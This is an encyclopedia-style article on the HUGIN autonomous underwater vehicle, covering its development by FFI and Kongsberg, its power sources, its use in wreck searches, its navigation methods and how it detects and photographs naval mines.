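# HUGIN: the autonomous underwater vehicle developed by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) and Kongsberg

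## How HUGIN was developed and sold

HUGIN is a family of robot submarines that map the seabed and search it for objects such as shipwrecks and naval mines. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) developed it with the industrial group Kongsberg. Kongsberg's side of the work began at Simrad, a maker of sonars and echo sounders, which became Kongsberg Simrad in 1997 and later Kongsberg Maritime. The group's Discovery division now sells the vehicles. Oil companies, survey firms, scientists and navies use them.

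A HUGIN is an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), which carries its own power and runs without a cable to a ship. A remotely operated vehicle (ROV) gets its power and steering commands from a ship through a cable. In Offshore's *Autonomous vehicle primed for 2,000-meter seabed survey* (1997), Martin Sigmundstad of the Norwegian oil company Statoil explained that an ROV uses more of its power to pull the cable as depth increases. This slows the ROV, so the survey takes longer and costs more. Sonars towed behind a ship also lose speed and positioning accuracy with depth.

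Operating without a cable creates other difficulties. Seawater absorbs radio waves, so neither radio commands nor satellite positioning signals reach a submerged vehicle. Sound travels well in water, so AUVs exchange messages with ships over an acoustic link, which carries data at a low rate. An AUV must also carry all its own energy, and HUGIN grew out of an attempt to solve the energy problem.

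### The seawater battery and AUV Demo

Per Thoresen, a research director at FFI, proposed in the late 1970s that fuel cells or seawater batteries could power small submarines. The idea became practical around 1990, according to *HUGIN*, a history FFI published in 2005. A seawater battery uses up magnesium and takes oxygen from the surrounding water. Two FFI researchers, Tor Garshol and Øistein Hasvold, designed an electrode shaped like a bottle brush that took up oxygen much better than earlier ones. Hasvold towed a test battery behind his sailing boat, with two reefs in the sail to keep the speed down.

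The battery needed about 20 litres of water per second at four knots. Per Espen Hagen, an engineer who later left FFI for Kongsberg, recalls in Midtbø's *How decades of experience helped perfect Kongsberg's AUVs* that FFI decided to get this flow by moving the battery through the sea. Water entered at the vehicle's nose and left near the widest part of the hull, and the difference in pressure between the two openings pushed it through the cells. The battery also required the vehicle to run without a tether, the feature that later sold HUGIN to oil companies. Nils Størkersen, the project's leader, says in FFI's *The story of Hugin* that the drag of a cable would have slowed the vehicle so much that the concept would have failed.

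FFI's management disagreed about the project, and it went ahead only when the Intelligence Staff of the Norwegian High Command agreed to fund a "feasibility study" that in practice included building a complete vehicle. The vehicle, AUV Demo, was running underwater after a year and a half. It had eight pre-set missions, and an operator on a ship could change its depth and course with acoustic commands.

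On 5 May 1993 the team on the research ship *H U Sverdrup II* sent AUV Demo from Færder lighthouse towards Denmark, set to turn back halfway. After a couple of mishaps they called it to the surface, fixed the faults and sent it down again. It covered 109 nautical miles (about 200 kilometres) and had about 90% of its energy left. FFI also quotes a range of 1,200 nautical miles, based on a laboratory test in which an identical battery discharged for almost three weeks under simulated conditions. No vehicle travelled that far, but the figure is plausible because covering 109 nautical miles on a tenth of the energy implies a range of about 1,100.

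Sources date HUGIN's beginnings differently because they count from different events. *HUGIN-AUV Concept and operational experiences to date* (Marthiniussen, Vestgård and colleagues, 2004) dates Kongsberg Simrad's first AUV to the late 1980s, and the Research Council of Norway also places it in the 1980s. That work came before the company's cooperation with FFI. FFI's 2019 timeline starts in 1990, the year of the battery breakthrough. *The HUGIN Autonomous Underwater Vehicle for Forward Mine Hunting Operations* (Hagen, Størkersen and Vestgård) counts from 1991, when FFI began to develop AUV Demo. The project called HUGIN started in 1995.

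### Statoil and the "virtual tether"

Military funding stopped after the 1993 demonstration. The armed forces had no AUVs in their plans or budgets, and they intended to use vehicles on cables for mine hunting. Sceptics also argued that the armed forces had nothing to gain from removing the cable because they would mostly operate in less than 400 metres of water.

Thoresen turned to the oil industry instead, and in 1993 he met Sigmundstad over coffee at Fornebu, outside Oslo. Norway had just opened the Vøring Plateau to oil exploration, where the water is up to 1,500 metres deep, and Statoil (now Equinor) lacked an efficient way to map such depths in detail. A joint study in 1994 concluded that untethered vehicles could compete below 600 metres, and that any other technology was unlikely to do the job efficiently below 1,000 metres.

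Statoil, Simrad and FFI started the HUGIN project the next year, with the Norwegian diving and subsea company NUTEC (later NUI) as the future operator. The name stands for High-precision Untethered Geosurvey and INspection system. It is also the name of one of Odin's ravens, which flew out every morning to gather information and always came back. FFI's popular account credits Statoil with the funding, but the institute's longer history, which is probably more accurate, also lists Simrad, NUTEC and a state fund for industrial and regional development. The budget was 35 million kroner, according to Offshore.

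FFI built the vehicle itself, its battery and the system for launching and recovering it, and wrote the navigation and control software. Simrad supplied the electronics, cabling, sensors, acoustic positioning and acoustic links, and took on a growing share of the programming.

Survey companies at the time used ROVs, and Størkersen suspects that they saw AUVs as a threat. The team therefore played down the vehicle's independence. "We didn't sell it as an autonomous submarine," Størkersen told FFI. They presented it as a remotely operated vehicle with a "virtual tether", an acoustic link that let a ship follow the vehicle, look at samples of its data and override its plan.

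Detailed seabed maps required more accurate positions than HUGIN could work out alone, so a ship had to stay nearby and send corrections. Hagen and colleagues explain that the developers also used this connection for manual control and quality checks, which made the survey industry readier to accept the technology. HUGIN's early commercial success is therefore evidence for using an untethered vehicle under supervision, but we can infer little from it about how the vehicle performs alone.

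### Two operations in 1997

HUGIN compared well with ROVs in two separate operations in 1997, which are easy to confuse because both were run from the ship *Seaway Commander*.

In June, Statoil and FFI tested HUGIN against Solo, an established ROV, at depths of 300 to 350 metres in Boknafjorden, on Norway's west coast. Solo had a well-trained team, while HUGIN was not quite finished and was operated by researchers and engineers with little experience at sea. Stolt Comex Seaways, the survey contractor that provided the ship, analysed the results and found HUGIN three to four times as efficient. The 1994 study had put the break-even depth at 600 metres, but HUGIN clearly outperformed Solo at little more than half that depth. The Norwegian Navy also worked at these depths, so the trial weakened the argument that the military had no use for an untethered vehicle.

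The good result led Statoil to ask for HUGIN on a real job, more than a year before the system was due to be finished. Between September and November the first vehicle, HUGIN I, mapped 460 line kilometres of the planned route for a gas pipeline from the Åsgard field to the terminal at Kalstø. Marthiniussen and colleagues describe the job as a survey of a 200-kilometre corridor and say HUGIN was four times as efficient as the ROV. The two lengths are compatible because a survey vehicle can run several parallel lines along the same corridor.

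There is reason for some caution about the Åsgard ratio. HUGIN I could stay down for only six hours at a time, and the ship's ROV took over whenever HUGIN was on deck for charging or maintenance. Neither FFI nor Marthiniussen and colleagues explain whether the comparison includes those hours, and both were reporting on their own product. The June trial is better evidence because an outside company that used ROVs itself did the analysis, although the result is reported by FFI.

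### The sale to C&C Technologies

The second vehicle, HUGIN II, went to NUI, which named it *NUI Explorer* in 1999. It arrived just as oil prices collapsed and oil companies cut their exploration. NUI won most of the work of this kind on the Norwegian shelf, but that was not enough to keep the vehicle busy.

HUGIN's international breakthrough came the same year, when Kongsberg Simrad sold one to C&C Technologies, a survey company in Louisiana. American, Canadian and other manufacturers had competed for the order, and the US government had already put several hundred million dollars into domestic AUV development. FFI attributes the win chiefly to HUGIN's power source and the institute's skill in inertial navigation, and partly to two years of commercial experience. C&C paid for practically all of the new development and got a vehicle that could dive to 3,000 metres and follow a route of waypoints,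 with new control software and a collision-avoidance sensor. Kongsberg delivered this HUGIN 3000 in July 2000.

FFI and Kongsberg both report that it then completed three years of planned mapping in the Gulf of Mexico in eight months, about four and a half times as fast as planned, though neither explains what the plan had assumed. Marthiniussen and colleagues report a smaller gain, putting the time and cost of HUGIN surveys at between a third and a half of those for surveys with deep-towed sonar. Dave Alleman, who was responsible for one customer's purchase of the later HUGIN 4500, told Kongsberg Maritime that HUGIN worked at half the price and in a quarter of the time of other vehicles. All these figures show a large gain, but its exact size is uncertain, and they all come from the developers or from a customer in the company's own publicity.

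HUGIN's speed limited its sales. The Norwegian survey firm Geoconsult received the next vehicle in August 2002, as MarineLink reported in *Geoconsult Takes Delivery of HUGIN 3000-GC* (2002). The vehicles operated by C&C, NUI and Geoconsult could then meet the whole world's demand for such surveys. HUGIN had become its own worst enemy, in the words of FFI's history, and Kongsberg had to look harder for other markets.

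### From aluminium and peroxide to lithium

HUGIN's power source changed twice. The seawater battery in AUV Demo supplied roughly 1 volt at 300 amperes, or 300 watts. HUGIN needed about 300 watts to hold four knots and another 300 for its sensors and communications, and Statoil required it to operate under water for 36 hours.

Hasvold and Størkersen sketched the replacement at an airport in the United States. They swapped the battery's seawater for potassium hydroxide, a lye that conducts electricity about twenty times better, and continuously added hydrogen peroxide as a source of oxygen. Magnesium stops reacting in lye, so they used aluminium instead, building on a cell that FFI had developed for the Norwegian Army. Engineers call this a semi fuel cell because the metal is already inside, while the oxidant flows in during use. It powered HUGIN II for 36 hours, and the larger version in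 the HUGIN 3000 stored 40 kilowatt-hours.

The chemistry was inconvenient for a navy because its ships would have needed regular supplies of lye and peroxide, so FFI looked for something rechargeable. In 1999 it replaced HUGIN I's nickel-cadmium battery with a lithium-ion one that was half the size and had slightly more capacity. *Why fuel cells for HUGIN Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Hasvold, 2006) dates the lithium polymer battery of the HUGIN 1000, a smaller naval model, to 2003 and 2004. Lithium polymer batteries tolerate the pressure of the surrounding sea, which left more room in the hull for sensors. The aluminium cell remained in use until 2008, and new HUGINs now run on lithium-ion batteries.

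### Models and buyers

The HUGIN vehicles that searched the Indian Ocean in 2018 could dive ten times as deep as the first HUGIN. Haraldsen, a Kongsberg communication manager, gave their specifications before the search.

| Model | Depth | Endurance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUGIN I (1996) | 600 m | 6 hours | Offshore; FFI |
| HUGIN II (1997–98) | 600 m | 36 hours | Offshore; FFI |
| HUGIN 3000 (2000) | 3,000 m | 48 hours nominal; later given as over 60 | Hagen and colleagues; Marthiniussen and colleagues |
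| HUGIN 1000 (2004) | 600 m | about 24 hours | Marthiniussen and colleagues |
| HUGIN for deep search (2018) | 6,000 m | about 48 hours | Haraldsen |

Kongsberg has since added the HUGIN Superior, which also reaches 6,000 metres and carries a larger set of sensors, and the HUGIN Endurance, which the company says can operate for 15 days. The HUGIN Edge, which has a new low-drag hull, followed in 2022.

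The total number of vehicles sold is unclear. Identifiable deliveries and orders come to at least 19: one each for NUI, C&C, Geoconsult, the Dutch survey group Fugro and the Norwegian Offshore Directorate, eight in the fleet of the search company Ocean Infinity, and six for the Norwegian Navy. The true total must be higher, because this count leaves out most foreign navies and repeat orders. Kongsberg, which measures use by distance, claimed more than 700,000 line kilometres of commercial survey in 2014, according to Marine Technology News.

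### The searches for MH370 and the ARA *San Juan*

HUGIN's best-known civilian work has been searching for wrecks. Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 with 239 people aboard, and an international search of more than 120,000 square kilometres of seabed did not find it. In January 2018 Ocean Infinity sent the ship *Seabed Constructor* to continue the search, under an agreement that Malaysia would pay only if the company found the aircraft. Marine Technology News reported a fleet of eight HUGINs working simultaneously, each on its own mission plan, but FFI's popular account gives the number as six.

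The search found nothing, but it covered over 112,000 square kilometres in just over three months of operational days, according to Hydro International's *Ocean Infinity's Search for MH370 Ends* (2018). The earlier search had taken two and a half years to cover about the same area. Ocean Infinity's technical chief later gave Kongsberg (2020) a higher figure of 125,000 square kilometres in 138 days. Most of the gain in speed came from running many vehicles at once from one ship, which is impractical with cables.

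The same ship succeeded later that year in finding the Argentine submarine ARA *San Juan*, which had vanished on 15 November 2017 with 44 crew. After two months of searching with five AUVs, Ocean Infinity located the wreck on 17 November 2018 in a ravine at a depth of 920 metres, or 907 metres according to DW. FFI's account identifies the five vehicles as HUGINs, but it wrongly dates the discovery to 2017, the year the submarine sank, and gives the depth as 800 metres. That depth probably comes from the Argentine navy's first announcement, which AFP's *Wreck of Argentine submarine found year after disappearance* (2018) quoted.

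Ocean Infinity resumed the search for MH370 in December 2025, but that phase ended in January without findings, as Malaysia's transport ministry confirmed in AFP's *New hunt for flight MH370 ends with no clues to 12-year mystery* (2026). Malaysia then extended the contract to 30 June 2027. The newest phase began on 6 December 2026 and will last 60 days in total, with breaks for weather. Schuler's *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (2026) gives the target area as 15,000 square kilometres and the success fee as $70 million. Neither Schuler nor ABC News' *Malaysia resumes search for MH370 airliner missing for 12 years* (2026) identifies the underwater vehicles aboard the ship *Armada 86-05*, so it is unclear whether HUGINs are being used this time.

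### What civilian demand did for the military product

Some of the largest orders now come from governments. In October 2026 the US Department of War's Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, added $54 million to an existing agreement with Kongsberg, mostly for AUVs of several kinds. An American delegation had earlier spent a week watching the vehicles in the water at Horten, where Kongsberg develops HUGIN, according to Defense Mirror's *Kongsberg Discovery has Completed In water Demo of HUGIN Autonomous Underwater Vehicle*. Kongsberg said in its press release, published by Naval News as *KONGSBERG secures US government contract for underwater capabilities* (2026), that it had signed AUV contracts worth 1.7 billion kroner across all markets so far that year. The release does not split that sum between civilian and military buyers.

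Civilian agencies are also buying HUGIN vehicles. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate, which used to hire private contractors for deep-sea mapping, sent its own HUGIN Superior on a first expedition to the northern Norwegian Sea in June 2026. A data centre affiliated with the University of Bergen operates the vehicle, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway Deploys New Deep-Sea Mapping AUV on First Expedition* (2026).

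Kongsberg's Bjørn Jalving, who worked on AUV Demo as a conscript, told Haraldsen that the military vehicle would never have got as far as it had without success on the civilian market. He also claimed that HUGINs had charted every deep-sea oil field in the world, but this is a company boast unsupported by any list of fields. His claim about the civilian market has better support. Hagen and colleagues wrote in 2001 that civilian interests had paid for most of the general development, the parts that any AUV needs. Survey companies also used the vehicles day after day, and the faults they found led to repairs and redesigns that a few naval trials a year would not have prompted.

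The oil industry and the military both paid for HUGIN's development. Military money had produced AUV Demo and the army cell behind HUGIN's aluminium battery, and some of the navigation expertise came from a missile project. The civilian market sustained HUGIN's development between the working prototype and a product that the Navy was willing to buy. The Navy began to seriously consider buying it after a mine-hunting demonstration in 2001. Navies needed some capabilities that survey customers did not. Survey customers were content to have a ship follow the vehicle, but a minehunter's crew wants to stay well away from the minefield. FFI therefore spent its limited military funds on navigation without a ship, sharper sonar and software for detecting mines.

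## How HUGIN knows where it is

A sonar image of a mine or a pipeline is of little use unless the object's position is known. HUGIN cannot receive GPS signals under water, so it takes a GPS fix before it dives and then calculates its position from its own movements. The error grows as the vehicle travels. Engineers can slow that growth with better sensors, or they can periodically correct the position using outside measurements.

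### From accelerations to a position

HUGIN's inertial navigation uses three accelerometers and three gyros. The gyros measure how fast the vehicle is turning, and a computer adds up these rotations to find which way the vehicle points. The computer then converts the measured accelerations into north, east and vertical components and removes the effect of gravity. It adds up the accelerations to get the velocity, then adds up the velocities to get the position.

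Small errors add up in the same way. A constant acceleration error *a* causes a position error of about ½*at*² after time *t*. Hegrenæs, Ramstad and colleagues report in *Validation of a New Generation DVL for Underwater Vehicle Navigation* that the accelerometers in a HUGIN used in a 2016 sea trial had a typical error of 25 millionths of gravity. Uncorrected, that error alone would put the vehicle's estimated position off by about 40 metres after ten minutes.

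A pressure sensor measures depth. The one in the trial was accurate to 0.01% of its 3,000-metre range, or 30 centimetres. Horizontal position is much harder to determine, and for that HUGIN depends on its Doppler velocity log, which sends beams of sound at the seabed and measures the change in frequency of the echoes to get the vehicle's speed along each beam. Because the log measures speed directly, its errors are integrated only once, so a constant error makes the position drift in proportion to time instead of time squared. Gade (2018) writes in *Inertial Navigation*, a doctoral thesis that draws on years of work at FFI, that the log is usually the most important sensor for limiting drift. AUVs in general still rely on this combination, according to *Information-Aided DVL Calibration* (2026).

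The log works only near the bottom. The two models in the 2016 trial had ranges of 180 and 200 metres, so a vehicle diving to 3,000 metres spends most of its descent without a measurement of its speed over the seabed. It can measure its speed through the water instead, but then it has to estimate the current. Gade found that a mathematical model of the vehicle's motion also reduces the drift considerably when the log drops out.

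A calculation called a Kalman filter combines all these measurements, giving more weight to the less uncertain ones. Suppose the inertial system gives a position with an uncertainty of 10 metres, and an independent measurement gives one with an uncertainty of 2 metres. The filter weights them by the inverse squares of these uncertainties, so the second measurement gets 96% of the weight. The combined position has an uncertainty slightly below 2 metres.

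HUGIN's filter applies this idea to errors. It compares the velocities from the inertial system and the log, and estimates how much of the difference each sensor caused. It keeps a running estimate of the errors that change slowly and uses it to correct the inertial system. The result depends on realistic settings. If an engineer sets the log's uncertainty too low, the filter follows noisy speed measurements too closely. Hegrenæs and colleagues note that these settings traditionally stayed fixed for a whole mission. The newer log in their trial, made by the Norwegian company Nortek, estimates its own noise with every ping, which would let the filter adjust as conditions change.

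### How the error grows

On a straight line, the drift has two parts. The error along the track is the percentage error in speed multiplied by the distance. HUGIN's older log had a specified error of about 0.4% of speed. At 2 metres per second (roughly four knots), the vehicle covers 7,200 metres in an hour, so the error along the track would be about 29 metres.

The error across the track is the heading error, in radians, multiplied by the distance travelled. HUGIN finds north by sensing the Earth's rotation with its gyros. The horizontal part of that rotation, which points north, shrinks with the cosine of the latitude, so the heading becomes less accurate towards the poles. A typical heading error is 0.02 degrees divided by the cosine of the latitude. At 45 degrees north this is 0.028 degrees, or 0.00049 radians, and the vehicle drifts about 3.5 metres sideways in an hour. At 70 degrees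 north, near Tromsø, it drifts about 7 metres.

These figures suggest that speed error matters far more than heading error, but calibration can remove most of it. Engineers compare the log's measurements with an accurate track from another source, then correct for the angle at which the log sits in the hull and for any constant percentage error.

In the 2016 trial, in the Oslo Fjord off Horten, the calculated position drifted by only 1.2 metres over 6 kilometres, or 0.02% of the distance. A ship followed HUGIN throughout and recorded the vehicle's position about once a second. HUGIN ran straight for an hour at 2 metres per second, then spent two and a half hours at various speeds and heights above the bottom. The engineers calibrated the Nortek log with data from the second part only, and tested it on 6 kilometres of the straight run.

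That is five times better than the 0.1% that Kongsberg specified for the whole navigation system, but the test measured the log's error almost by itself, because it took the vehicle's heading from the reference track. The reference heading had an uncertainty of 0.03 degrees, and an error of that size would move the vehicle about 3 metres sideways over 6 kilometres. Heading can therefore become the larger source of error once the log is well calibrated. The trial was also short, and employees of Kongsberg and Nortek reported it.

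Much of the remaining error disappears when the vehicle searches an area, because it usually runs back and forth along parallel lines. If the measured speed is 0.1% too high, the calculated position is a metre too far north after a kilometre northwards. On the way back, the same error moves it a metre too far south, and the two errors cancel. A constant heading error cancels too, because a shift to the right of the track is eastwards on the way north and westwards on the way south.

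*DVL Velocity Aiding in the HUGIN 1000 Integrated Inertial Navigation System* (Jalving, Gade and colleagues, 2004) describes this effect for the naval model. Some error remains because the lines gradually advance across the area in one direction and because sensor errors can change between lines. A percentage drift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the shape of the route.

### Measuring speed with the sonar

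HUGIN's synthetic aperture sonar offers a second way to measure speed. The sonar has a row of receivers along the hull, and the vehicle moves less than the length of that row between pings. Some receivers therefore record the second ping from almost the same places where others recorded the first, and their echoes from the seabed are nearly identical. The computer finds which receivers match, works out how far the vehicle moved, and divides that distance by the time between the pings to get the speed.

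The sonar needs this measurement anyway, because it can form a sharp image only if its own movement is measured to within a fraction of a wavelength. FFI and Kongsberg were already developing it as a navigation aid when *A Toolbox of Aiding Techniques for the HUGIN AUV* (Jalving, Gade and colleagues, 2004) called it "potentially revolutionary". It later became part of the system that navigates the vehicle during a mission. *HUGIN Superior Increased Survey Productivity* (Mills, 2018) gave the resulting accuracy as better than 0.04% of the distance travelled. An older Kongsberg figure for navigation without outside help was 0.08%.

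Kongsberg still quotes 0.04% for the HUGIN Superior. Kongsberg Discovery's *HUGIN Superior* data sheet gives this as a "CEP50" value for travel in a straight line, meaning that half of the errors should be smaller. After 100 kilometres, the vehicle would have an even chance of being within 40 metres of its calculated position.

The longest test was a multi-week mission by the larger HUGIN Endurance in 2024. Ten hours into the dive, the vehicle got its last outside position update, from a beacon on the seabed. It returned with an error of about 0.02% of the distance travelled, according to Kongsberg Discovery's *Smashing AUV records, HUGIN Endurance completes a multi-week fully autonomous mission*. The mission met the advertised range of 1,200 nautical miles (about 2,200 kilometres), so the error was roughly 440 metres.

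An error of 440 metres is small enough for a vehicle to find its way home after weeks under water, but far too large for charting a pipeline or a mine. The result also doesn't prove that HUGIN drifts by only 0.02% on a straight line, because the route included survey areas as well as straight legs of 60 to 300 nautical miles, and any legs in opposite directions would have cancelled some of the drift. Kongsberg reported only the error on return, and the error could have been larger or smaller along the way.

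### Recalculating the track after the mission

During a mission, the Kalman filter can use only the measurements made so far. FFI's NavLab software processes the recorded data afterwards, so its estimate for each moment can also use measurements made after that moment. This method is known as smoothing.

A vehicle might get a GPS fix before diving and another when it surfaces ten hours later, 20 metres from its estimated position. The second fix corrects the vehicle's present position, but the data it collected during the dive still have the old position errors. NavLab can work backwards from the fix and spread the correction over the whole track. The position is then most uncertain somewhere in the middle of the dive instead of at the end. Hegrenæs and colleagues write that this smoothing helps most when position updates are rare.

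NavLab also contains a simulator, which engineers can use to estimate how a sensor or route will perform before going to sea (Gade, 2005, *NavLab, a Generic Simulation and Post-processing Tool for Navigation*). Kongsberg now sells the processing software as Sunstone Postea. Such software can correct the position of an image, but it cannot fill in a strip of seabed that the vehicle missed because it was off course.

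### Position updates and what they cost

The simplest way to correct the drift is to surface for a GPS fix. Surfacing takes time and energy, especially in deep water, and the position estimate starts to drift again during the next descent. A vehicle at the surface can also give away a secret operation.

A ship following HUGIN can send it position updates without interrupting the dive. The ship gets its own position from GPS and exchanges sound signals with the vehicle. The signals' travel time gives the distance, and small differences in the signal's arrival across a group of receivers under the ship give the direction. The ship then calculates the vehicle's position and sends it down over the acoustic link.

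The main source of error in this method is the measurement of direction. Kongsberg's HiPAP system, which the ship carried in the 2016 trial, measured distance to within 2 centimetres but direction only to about 0.1 degrees. At a distance of 1,000 metres, an error of 0.1 degrees shifts the position by 1.7 metres, and the shift grows with depth. Combining many updates with the inertial system reduces the error. Kongsberg's rule of thumb is an error of 1 metre for every 1,000 metres of depth during the mission, and less after processing.

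A transponder on the seabed can replace the ship. It replies to the vehicle's sound signals, and the time each reply takes gives the distance between them. Since the vehicle's depth is known, one distance places it somewhere on a circle around the transponder. The vehicle moves on and measures again, and the inertial system supplies the distance and direction between the two points. After several measurements along a suitable route, only one position fits them all.

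Gade reports that navigation with a single transponder has been nearly as accurate as navigation with a ship following the vehicle. Older acoustic systems needed several transponders, so using one saves a good deal of work. But someone still has to place the transponder and measure its position, and it helps only while the vehicle is within acoustic range. The method therefore suits repeated work in one area better than a long transit or a search in enemy-controlled waters.

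### Matching the seabed to a map

In terrain navigation, the vehicle measures the depth of the seabed around it and looks for the place on a stored map where the depths match. It can do this without a ship or a transponder. Engineers first developed the technique for aircraft and cruise missiles.

HUGIN's software lays a grid of possible positions over the map and gives each one a probability. With each new depth measurement, the probability rises where the map agrees with the measurement and falls elsewhere. A ridge or slope soon rules out most positions, but a flat area may leave many. Once the probability is concentrated around one position, the software passes that position to the Kalman filter as an update. In suitable terrain, the accuracy is about equal to the map's grid spacing, according to Ånonsen, Hagen and Telle (2020), in *Terrain navigation techniques for AUV MCM operations*.

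Terrain navigation may need less relief on the seabed than one would expect. In *Terrain referenced navigation using sand dunes and sand ripples* (2018), Ove Kent Hagen and Ånonsen of FFI tested it in shallow water with an unknown tide, which shifts all the measured depths up or down. Their software therefore estimated the tide and errors in the speed of sound along with the horizontal position. It found the vehicle's position more often over large dunes than over a flat area with small ripples, but when it succeeded over the ripples, it was at least as accurate. This required a high-resolution depth sensor, and ripples can only help if the map shows them too.

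FFI and the Norwegian Navy tested terrain navigation on a realistic mission in the Oslo Fjord in January 2020. One of the Navy's new HUGINs first ran search patterns with its sonar and then went back to photograph interesting objects. The terrain map, built from an earlier AUV mission, had a 5-by-5-metre grid and covered only part of the area. HUGIN took a GPS fix, dived, and stayed under for about 20 hours with terrain navigation as its only source of position updates.

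When HUGIN surfaced, its calculated position was about 5 metres from the GPS position. The researchers then used NavLab to recalculate the position without the terrain updates, and the result was about 16 metres off. The comparison is fair because both figures come from the same dive and the same sensors.

Ånonsen and colleagues point out that the 5-metre figure is valid only for the time of the GPS fix. HUGIN could have been further off when it passed an object hours earlier, and a mine-clearance team would need to know its position at that point. The researchers also compared the whole track with a version that NavLab had calculated without terrain updates. The two mostly agreed within the expected uncertainty, which makes a serious false match unlikely. But the NavLab track had no position updates for 20 hours, so it was too uncertain to confirm an accuracy of 5 metres throughout.

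If HUGIN travelled at about 2 metres per second, it covered some 144 kilometres, so its 16-metre drift without terrain updates was only about 0.01% of the distance. Kongsberg has given a much higher figure of 0.04% to 0.1% for a straight line, so the search lines had probably cancelled much of the error. Terrain navigation might make a larger difference on a long straight route, if a map existed.

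Where there is no map, the vehicle can make one during its first pass and use it when it returns. Such a map contains the vehicle's position errors, so HUGIN cannot use it to determine its exact position on the Earth. The map is still good enough for HUGIN to return to an object it detected earlier and photograph it. In 2020, Ånonsen and colleagues listed the proper handling of these maps as future work.

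### Why survey companies still use a ship

Most commercial surveys still need more accurate positions than HUGIN can maintain alone, as they did in the 1990s. Richard Mills of Kongsberg explained the customers' view: "beautiful data is worthless if you do not know where it is." With a ship overhead, Kongsberg's rule of thumb gives an error of about 3 metres in 3,000 metres of water, however far the vehicle travels. At a drift of 0.04%, an unaided vehicle travelling in a straight line would exceed that error after 7.5 kilometres, or about an hour. By the end of a 200-kilometre pipeline route, it would be about 80 metres off.

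The other aids suit this work less well. A company surveying a new area seldom has a detailed map to navigate by, and a long route would need many transponders. A ship also lets surveyors catch faulty data before they waste hours of work. Companies have, however, used HUGIN without a ship to follow pipelines in less than 30 metres of water, and on missions with seabed transponders. Kongsberg Maritime's *HUGIN Endurance* data sheet advertises that model for surveys without a support vessel, using speed measured by sonar, terrain navigation and single transponders to limit the drift.

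Following HUGIN with a crewed ship is expensive partly because the ship could be doing other work, such as taking seabed samples or operating an ROV. In March 2026 the offshore services company Oceaneering (2026) had a small uncrewed surface vessel follow a HUGIN Superior instead, for about 17 hours over two dives. The uncrewed vessel sent the position updates and relayed commands, while the crewed ship stayed available for other tasks and emergencies. Oceaneering reported that positions were about as accurate as with a conventional ship, but it published no measurements.

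## How HUGIN searches for mines

Norway counts on allied reinforcements arriving by sea in a war, so its navy must be able to clear mines from the fjords and harbours they would use. Navies have traditionally relied on minehunters, ships that search the seabed with a sonar on the hull or on a cable. This method works best in shallow water over a fairly flat bottom, but many Norwegian fjords are hundreds of metres deep and have steep rock sides.

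Depth makes the sonar image coarser, because a sonar separates objects by their direction, and the same small angle spans a greater width further away. Depth also shortens a mine's shadow, the dark patch behind it in the image where it has blocked the sound. The shadow's shape helps an operator tell a mine from a rock. Its length is roughly the mine's height times its horizontal distance from the sonar, divided by the sonar's height above the seabed.

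Hagen, Størkersen and colleagues report in *Operational military use of the HUGIN AUV in Norway* that HUGIN I recorded a dummy mine about 50 metres away in September 2002 while travelling 15 metres above the bottom. At that height and distance, an object half a metre tall casts a sonar shadow about 1.7 metres long. The water was 180 to 200 metres deep, so with a sonar on a ship's hull at the same horizontal distance, the shadow would have been only about 13 centimetres long.

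Steep rock walls also make mines harder to find. Their echoes can drown out the echo from a mine, and ledges can hide the mine completely. A ship can lower its sonar closer to the bottom, but it then has to steer a long cable between the walls, and its crew is still close to the mines.

A search by ship can miss many objects, as in the Oslo Fjord. British aircraft mined the approaches to Oslo between 1940 and 1945, and Norwegian minehunters of the Oksøy class carried out a clearance in the mid-1990s. *Exploiting performance measures from advanced SAS systems for autonomous MCM operations* (Sæbø, 2019) reports that later searches found more than 30 new objects, and then several more in 2018. Sæbø, who managed FFI's research on underwater robotics, does not say how many were mines or which vehicles found them. The finds suggest that the original clearance was incomplete, but they do not measure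 how much better HUGIN is than a ship.

### From launch to a list of contacts

Mine hunting has four stages. Searchers detect an echo that might come from a mine, then classify the object as mine-like or harmless from its size and shape. They identify a mine-like object by inspecting it more closely, usually with a camera or a diver. Finally, they neutralise the mine by destroying it or making it safe. HUGIN detects and classifies objects and takes photographs for identification, but other equipment neutralises the mines.

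Before launch, operators mark out the search area and choose the direction and spacing of the search lines. HUGIN then runs back and forth along the lines while its sonar scans a strip of seabed on each side. During the dive, onboard computers turn the echoes into images, and target recognition software searches the images for mine-like objects.

The result is a list of contacts, which usually needs cleaning up. *Autonomous object identification in mine countermeasure missions* (Krogstad, Wiig and colleagues, 2011) describes how FFI's software does this. The software discards contacts with low confidence scores, then merges those that lie close together and averages their positions, since the sonar often records the same object from several survey lines. A planning program then plots a route past the remaining contacts, and HUGIN goes back to photograph them, navigating by the depth map it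 made during the search.

HUGIN needs this second pass because light travels only a short way through seawater, so a camera has to come within metres of an object. Photographing the whole area from that height would take far too long. The Norwegian Navy's four newest HUGINs carry a black-and-white still camera and a laser camera for this work, along with the sonar and a depth-mapping echo sounder. For each contact, operators get a position, a small sonar image and, if the second pass succeeds, a photograph.

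### Synthetic aperture sonar

An ordinary side-looking sonar shows an object's shape poorly. The smallest detail it can separate along the vehicle's track is roughly the range times the wavelength, divided by the length of the antenna. With a 1-metre antenna and a wavelength of 1.5 centimetres, that is 1.5 metres at a range of 100 metres and 3 metres at 200 metres, so a mine a metre across would appear as a single bright spot.

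The antenna would have to be 37.5 metres long, several times the length of HUGIN, to resolve details of 4 centimetres at a range of 100 metres. HUGIN instead uses synthetic aperture sonar. It sends out many pings as it travels, and the computer combines the echoes as if one long antenna had recorded them all. Because the transmitter moves as well as the receivers, the vehicle has to travel only half that length, about 19 metres, which takes just over nine seconds at 2 metres per second.

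The resolution also stays the same as the range increases. A small antenna element of length *d* sends out sound in a beam about *λ*/*d* radians wide, where *λ* is the wavelength. An object at range *R* therefore stays in the beam while the vehicle travels *L* = *Rλ*/*d*. The resolution of the combined antenna is *Rλ*/(2*L*), or *d*/2. The range cancels out because a more distant object stays in the beam for longer, which makes the combined antenna longer. In theory, an element 8 centimetres long gives a resolution of 4 centimetres at any range where the echoes are clear enough.

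Resolution away from the vehicle's track depends on the bandwidth of each ping, which is the range of frequencies it contains. The HISAS 1030, a sonar that FFI and Kongsberg developed for HUGIN, uses a bandwidth of 30 kilohertz centred on 100 kilohertz. Dividing the speed of sound in water by twice the bandwidth gives a theoretical resolution limit of 2.5 centimetres.

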